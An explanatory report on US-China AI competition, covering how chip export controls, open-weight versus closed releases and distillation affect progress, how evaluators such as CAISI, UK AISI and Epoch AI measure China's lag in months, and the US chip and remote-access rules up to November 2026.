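# US-China AI competition: do export controls, closed models and shared research change the pace of progress?

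## What does it mean to speed up or slow down a country's AI?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. The leading American companies keep their strongest models on servers they control, where customers pay to use them, while many Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. Politicians, company heads and researchers regularly claim that one of these choices speeds AI up or slows it down. Their claims are hard to compare because some are about how far China trails, some about how quickly Chinese models improve, and some about how soon anyone will have much more powerful AI.

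### What it takes to build a model

A modern AI model is a large network of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training.

The most familiar stage is pretraining. Developers collect and clean an enormous amount of text, pictures and sound, then run it through the network so that it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips need fast memory and a great deal of electricity, and none of the three is much use without the others. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this cannot make up for its lack of chips and memory, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an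 essay on American worries about China. Qian also says that developers in both countries largely pretrain on the same, mostly Western, internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content.

Post-training turns the raw network into something people can use. Developers train it on worked examples, or have it attempt mathematics and programming problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Specialised data, practice problems with checkable answers, and skilled people are scarce at this stage. Compute (the computing work, or the chips that do it) used to matter less. The Safety Report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, described post-training as moderately compute-intensive, but that may already be out of date. Qian relays an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and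 will take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

Inference means running a finished model, and every question from a user takes some compute. "Reasoning" models use more because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Training and inference compete for the same chips, so a developer with too few of them has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, worked out from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

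AI companies spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, in periods running into 2025. If a follower can learn from the leader which experiments worked, it can avoid much of the other spending, and final runs should make up a larger share of its total. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is too close to OpenAI's to support it. With only three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

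Better methods have much the same effect as more chips. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach a given score, a developer's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A country can therefore lose chips and still gain effective compute if its methods improve fast enough.

### The companies, and how they release their models

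Five American developers had the most compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). The Chinese developers include start-ups and technology giants. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, startled investors with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (or Zhipu) the GLM models and Alibaba the Qwen models. Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei also have models, and Huawei designs chips too. The Chinese companies have far less money to spend. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

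Anyone can download, run and modify the trained weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays with its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can usually only send it requests, though some companies let customers adapt a closed model through its service. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. A company that has released a model's weights can keep its next model closed, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

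Rivals can still copy some of a closed model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models. They can also do it with a rival's by sending it a large number of questions and keeping the answers. The Safety Report notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. It adds that distillation spreads advanced capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the frontier (the most capable models of the day), because it needs an existing teacher.

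Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, technology or services may go to certain foreign users. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for items with both military and civilian uses, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls "dual-use". For AI, these have mostly been chips and the machines that make them. A November 2026 rule extends the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

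### Level, lag and rate

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had dropped to ninth by the middle of September. It dropped because American companies had released better models. A headline about China "falling behind" over those weeks would have been right about its rank, but wrong if read to mean that China's AI had become less capable.

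It helps to distinguish three quantities. A country's level is what its best models can do on a given date. China's lag is the time between the US frontier reaching a level and a Chinese model reaching it. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The rate is how fast the frontier moves, whichever country leads.

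A country's AI can improve faster and still fall further behind a rival's, or improve more slowly and still catch up, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a test today and the best Chinese model scores 95. Both countries gain 10 points a year, so China is six months behind. If nothing changes, they will score 120 and 115 in two years, with China still six months behind. Under an imaginary Policy A, a rush of investment raises the yearly gains to 18 points for the United States and 11.5 for China. Under an imaginary Policy B, everyone becomes more cautious, especially the Americans, and the yearly gains fall to 6 points for the United States and 7.5 for China.

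| | US score after two years | Chinese score after two years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 120 | 115 | 6 months |
| Policy A | 136 | 118 | 12 months |
| Policy B | 112 | 110 | 4 months |

Under Policy A, the lag doubles, because the US frontier passes 118 a year before China reaches it. An official who wants to keep China behind would call this a success. But China reaches 115 about three months sooner than it otherwise would, and the frontier reaches 120 after 13 months instead of 24, which is a bad result for anyone who wants more time to prepare. Policy B looks like a failure if the goal is to keep China behind, but a success if the goal is to have more time to prepare.

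A shrinking lag in months is not by itself evidence that the follower is doing better relative to the leader, because the lag also shrinks when both speed up equally. If both countries gained 20 points a year instead of 10, China would stay 5 points behind, but its lag would fall from six months to three because the leader would cover those 5 points in half the time.

All of this concerns the best models, but "a country's AI" usually means more than that. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care less about having the most advanced models than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. A country could lead in adoption with models that are a year old. Qian complains that people in the American debate confuse having the best models with using AI widely, and confuse both with inputs such as electricity and engineering graduates, so they treat strength in any of these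 as proof that China is about to win.

### Four channels

Government and company decisions can change the pace of AI by way of inputs, ideas, incentives or demand.

Inputs affect the pace of a country's AI most directly. A developer without enough chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. Money and staff are also inputs. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

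Ideas spread through papers, published weights, the outputs of rival models and people who change jobs. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's open-weight Llama. Z.ai has since adopted DeepSeek's method for cutting the cost of processing text. Denain and Wu add that a competitor may learn merely that something is possible and focus its efforts accordingly. No policy on papers or weights can prevent this unless the product itself is hidden. Researchers currently move mostly towards the United States. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

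How developers and governments use their inputs and ideas depends partly on whom they think they are racing. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow its own developers with excessive regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the frontier to slow, but he has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that a policy of extending the lead would hold back. Epoch AI thinks that commercial rivalry also probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5 after a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5's, rather than spend longer on a larger one.

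Demand matters because users bring in revenue that companies can spend on compute. Growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total has grown, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to roughly $50 billion, about three times its 2025 compute budget. The effect is less clear for a company short of chips, since each new user also takes up hardware that its researchers could have used.

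A single decision usually affects progress through several channels, and one may speed it up while another slows it down. If an American company keeps its best model closed, rivals learn less from it, which slows them. The company also earns more (Chan notes that closed American developers are far ahead of Chinese ones in direct revenue from their models) and can spend the money on its next model, which speeds up the frontier. This could plausibly lead to something like Policy A in practice. Open release helps rivals and leaves the developer with less money for its next model, though the developer can also use any improvements that outsiders publish.

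### Compared with what?

To say that a policy slowed China's AI is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and comparing events before and after the policy is a poor substitute. The first chip controls came in October 2022, and ChatGPT came out the following month, prompting Chinese developers to rush to build rivals. Their work in 2023 followed both events, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effect of ChatGPT.

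The same difficulty weakens two popular arguments about whether the controls work. Chinese models are only months behind, but this does not show that the controls failed. Chan attributes the small gap to a likely mixture of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. With unrestricted chips as well, Chinese developers might have caught up. China's remaining lag does not show that the controls are working either, because Chinese companies would have had less capital than American ones even without the controls.

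A recent example is Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026. It relays reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips, links this to tighter rules on renting computing power in Asia, and suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. This may well be right, but American companies had also released better models and strengthened their defences against distillation that autumn, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in ways that counted slightly against Chinese models. The November rule on remote computing was due to take effect only eight days before the article appeared, so any delay it had already caused would have come mainly from data centres acting before it took effect.

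Counterfactual reasoning also applies to open release. The Safety Report describes one way to judge the danger of an open-weight model, which is by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk its release adds to that from existing models and technologies, though this is complex to estimate in practice. The effect of a release on pace can be judged in the same way. Publishing a method brings the frontier forward by weeks at most if three other developers were about to publish something similar, but it might do so by a year if nobody else was close. The report also warns that many small additions to risk can add up to a large one, and the same applies to pace.

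Whether a policy speeds up or slows down a country's AI can also depend on the period considered. Chan thinks the chip controls have slowed China's AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, but have also spurred a national effort to build a chip industry that needs nothing from the United States. If he is right, the controls could leave China with less compute in 2026 than it would have had without them, but more in the 2030s.

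## How far behind the US frontier are Chinese models?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some newspapers that year reported that the gap had shrunk to weeks, or to 3%. The figures differ because evaluators test different skills and use different methods to turn test scores into a gap.

### Turning scores into months

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model on date *t*, and the model scores *s* on some test. A simple formula then gives its lag:

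lag = *t* − (release date of the first US model to score *s* or more)

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The first US model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. The two Chinese models' lags differ by three months, although their scores differ by less than two points, because the US frontier barely moved between August and November 2025.

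The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would lag by at least eight months. At the top, it would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. The lag is probably less uncertain than this, because most recent models have similarly wide ranges that stretch mainly upwards, which suggests that they share much of the error.

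A Chinese model rarely matches a US model's score exactly, because US scores rise in jumps as new models arrive every few weeks or months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure the gap: counting from the US model with the next higher score, as the formula does, counting from the one with the next lower score, or drawing a smooth line through the US scores and counting from that. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139.3. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6 and its o1, from December 2024, at 142.7. R1's gap is one month counting from o1, four months counting from o1-mini, and about three months counting from a straight line between the two.

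scaling01 prefers the smooth line, and with good reason. The first US model to pass a given score usually overshoots it, so counting from that model tends to understate the lag. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models may have this problem. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (most of them Chinese) have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 ECI points. But the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that speed 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch itself likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

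### What the evaluators found

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US capabilities by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model held the top score at any point. The four-month minimum does not fit the formula above, which gives one month for R1, but it would fit if the gap were counted from the last US record that R1 had beaten.

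The US government has its own tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, NIST, lists advancing American leadership in AI among its purposes, so it is not a neutral party. CAISI borrows its method from research on school exams, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

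1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. CAISI runs many models on many tasks, finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

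The six-month disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro does roughly as well as the leading US models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. It also fell well short on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which gives some protection against picking tests that favor American models. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to rely on CAISI's description of what it measures.

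Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on their own. Z.ai claimed that it ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. On hacking tasks it was level with Opus 4.6, from February, which put it four months behind.

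The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached much the same result on hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested each model on 70 short tasks and a longer simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated attack, so the institute estimates a gap of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated attack. UK AISI gives the short tasks more weight because it has more of them. It also warns against inferring a gap in other skills from these results.

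In the autumn, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave the same range for China as a whole, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half months. These figures are so close that they may come from the same data, in which case they count as one estimate.

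| Evaluator | Chinese model | Skills tested | Level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
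| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The company claimed that K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) called the most advanced model widely available. Artificial Analysis, which does not build models, placed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above K3, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). Within days, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the US lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it.

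The two government institutes tested K3 together before the weights came out. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

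The other test was the same simulated network attack that UK AISI had given to GLM-5.2. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best US models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3 was clearly ahead of the best Chinese model of a month earlier but clearly behind the leading US models. The institutes call the results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

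The size of the gap in months is partly a judgement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), read the joint assessment as showing a gap of about six months, and he put China as a whole six to eight months behind. McGuire wants the United States to cut China off from American computing power, which could bias his estimate, but it is close to other people's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four. He thought K3 was closer to the American models in post-training than in pretraining.

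In August, K3 still had 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, level with GLM-5.3, while Claude Opus 5 had 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 61, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 fell to ninth by the middle of September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. If Moonshot had released K3 two months later, it would have ranked around ninth from the start, and probably nobody would have written that the American lead was down to weeks.

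Ranks exaggerate such changes because they depend on how many models are ahead, not how far ahead they are. When several models score within a few points of one another, small improvements in the others can push a model down many places. One company can also take several places with nearly identical versions of a model.

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The gap between the leading US and Chinese models had been 3 points in August, but Artificial Analysis had since changed the tests in its index, so the August and November scores are not on the same scale. The new tests are probably why K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than K3 did in August, since it is hard to believe that Moonshot had made its model that much worse. American companies had certainly pulled further ahead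 in those three months, but comparing the two gaps does not show by how much.

### Weaknesses of the measures

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's annual AI Index. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record", though Stanford's figure had been lower six months earlier. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% below the leading American model on the Artificial Analysis index.

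These percentages come from different tests and are not comparable. More fundamentally, they depend on how hard the test is. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 99% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems, while Opus 4.8 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench the same three models got 42%, 61% and 78%. The mathematics test alone would suggest that China had caught up. When every good model solves nearly all the problems on a test, the test cannot show how far apart the models are, and any average that includes many such tests will make the gap look small.

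Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning as standard practice in the industry, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do this too, but the evidence suggests that it raises the scores of some Chinese models more, or at least that these models are good at a narrower range of tasks. Both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did worse against US models on CAISI's private test than on public coding tests. thezvi also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because Moonshot ran it at maximum effort. At that setting, it usually produced far more text per answer than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

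A related worry is that a model distilled from another model's outputs may do well on the kinds of task those outputs cover and worse on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor hacking results. If that is right, the measured lag would accurately describe what Chinese models can do but would be a poor guide to what Chinese developers could do alone. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

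Some errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. An outside tester may not know how to get a model to perform at its best. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested. Both institutes also ran several US models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public versions of those models refuse many hacking requests that K3 accepts, so the gap would be smaller for an attacker in practice than in these tests.

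DeepSeek V4 Pro was also much cheaper to use than Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid 28 cents per task with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, at the developers' advertised prices. For a company with a fixed budget and a lot of routine work, the Chinese model may well have been the better choice. This advantage may not last, since McGuire points out that Moonshot charges more for K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charge for some versions of their flagship models.

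All of these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can test. When GLM-5.2 appeared to match Opus 4.8 in June, Anthropic had already built Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Trump administration was still debating how to release them, as Axios reported in the same article. The lag between released models was then shorter than the lag between each country's best models. If US companies start holding models back longer for safety testing, the lag between released models will shrink even if Chinese developers get no better. Comparisons of released models can also overstate the US lead, because Chinese companies hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability.

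### Catching up and falling behind

Epoch has the longest series of comparable scores. The table shows lags, calculated with the lag formula and rounded to the nearest half-month, for six Chinese models that raised the country's best ECI score. The scores come from several editions of the index, and Epoch revises them between editions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gained almost two points between the December 2025 and May 2026 editions, equivalent to about six weeks of frontier progress.

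| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | First US model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, December 2024 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
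| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |

If anything, the lag was longer after mid-2025 than before, but the six points are too scattered to establish a trend. Other evaluators saw some narrowing. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in its July 2026 study. CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but that compares only two models, on slightly different sets of tests. The lag probably shrank a little between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. The estimates from the autumn and December are still around six or seven months, so they don't show the sudden collapse that the November index scores might suggest.

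The gap between US and Chinese models depends on when it is measured, partly because the lag in time grows daily between Chinese releases. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 was about two ECI points below Grok 4, which xAI released that month. By mid-November, the gap was almost nine points, because Gemini 3 Pro had raised the US score to 154 and no Chinese model had clearly improved on Qwen3. After several Chinese releases, the gap had narrowed by April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 was about six points below GPT-5.4 Pro.

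How large the gap seems also depends on what people compare it with. Chow recalls that some experts in late 2022 put the United States three years or more ahead. A six-month gap is a remarkable recovery from that position, but a disappointment after the claims that R1 and K3 had brought China level. The number of strong Chinese companies has also grown, which looks like catching up even when the best Chinese model is no closer to the best American one. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found the model behind the US leaders but took its release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. Since then, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have each led the Chinese field. Qian observes that people have kept describing China as catching up or even winning, although evaluations over the past year have consistently shown it behind. She attributes this largely to American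 anxiety.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, because the frontier now moves faster. Epoch measured progress of 14 ECI points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Seven months of progress is worth about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. thezvi wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors "but the months are denser now". In hacking, two US models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months does not indicate how soon open-weight models will match them.

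## Have US chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had, and this has probably lengthened China's lag. Nobody has measured by how much, partly because Chinese developers could rent American chips in other countries, which US rules did not clearly forbid until November 2026.

### The rules since 2022

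On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes the chip rule as a ban on anything at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. BIS says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. McGuire describes a broader aim of maximising the American lead in AI by making it hard for China to train and run models at scale. A few thousand smuggled chips might be enough to defeat the military aim, but would hardly matter to an AI industry that needs hundreds of thousands.

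The 2022 rule judged a chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS switched to "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The revision also tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through intermediaries. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

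In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences after all, but China then refused to let its companies import the chip.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny licences for such exports. In January 2026 it began deciding them case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for American buyers, have an outside party test the chips in the United States, and check who would use them, including remote users (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).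 Trump also imposed a 25% duty on foreign-made chips of this class that pass through the United States. The shipments that followed were small.

Meanwhile, Chinese demand had moved abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

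A second gap concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In May 2025, the administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden presidency that governed chip exports worldwide. It was then unclear whether a Chinese company's Malaysian branch could buy advanced chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that such sales had required a licence since 2023, Quartz (2026) reported. Nobody knows how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and BIS did not tell data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

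### Overseas data centres since November 2026

The rule on renting chips came into force on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese-headquartered company. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries on a US restricted list. The rule also covers chips that data centres already own, so an operator needs a licence if it starts supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company years after buying the chips. BIS will decide applications case by case. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule came into force, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.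 BIS confirmed that date in guidance on 1 December, according to VOA (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, The National Law Review reports. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million units is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. McGuire puts the largest data centre operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, each with about the same processing power as an H100. The threshold is thus about 0.3% of Colossus's capacity a year earlier.

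The limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones that share work. A Chinese company could in principle rent slightly less than the limit in each of many unconnected data centres. This might be enough for serving customers and running small experiments, but not for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Officials may find it hard to tell from outside whether a company that rents chips for recommendations uses them only for that.

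Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and meets reporting requirements. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to end up elsewhere.

It is uncertain how strictly the US government will apply all this. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that will be awkward to defend alongside its earlier advice.

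### How a shortage slows a developer

The compute available for a training run is

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × length of the run

A developer with half as many chips must train for twice as long or use half the compute. Training for longer helps only up to a point, because rivals release better models in the meantime. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so chips that were enough for a frontier run one year provide less than a quarter of the compute needed for one the next.

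A chip shortage may not reduce the size of a company's released models. Most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work before the final training run, so a developer can protect its flagship model by running fewer experiments. It then knows less about what works when it builds the next generation, which suffers as a result. Turning customers away to save chips also hurts the developer later, because the lost revenue could have paid for more compute.

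A simple calculation gives some idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the leader trains its models with *k* times as much compute as the follower, and multiplies its own compute by *g* every year. If nothing else differs between them, then

lag in years = log *k* / log *g*

With *g* at 4.2, a follower with half the leader's compute is about six months behind, and one with a seventh is about 16 months behind. These figures overstate the lag, because the follower can use today's methods, while the leader had only older ones when it had that much compute. If, for illustration, methods also became three times as efficient every year and the follower had all of them, effective compute would grow 12.6-fold a year. The lags would then be just over three months and about nine months.

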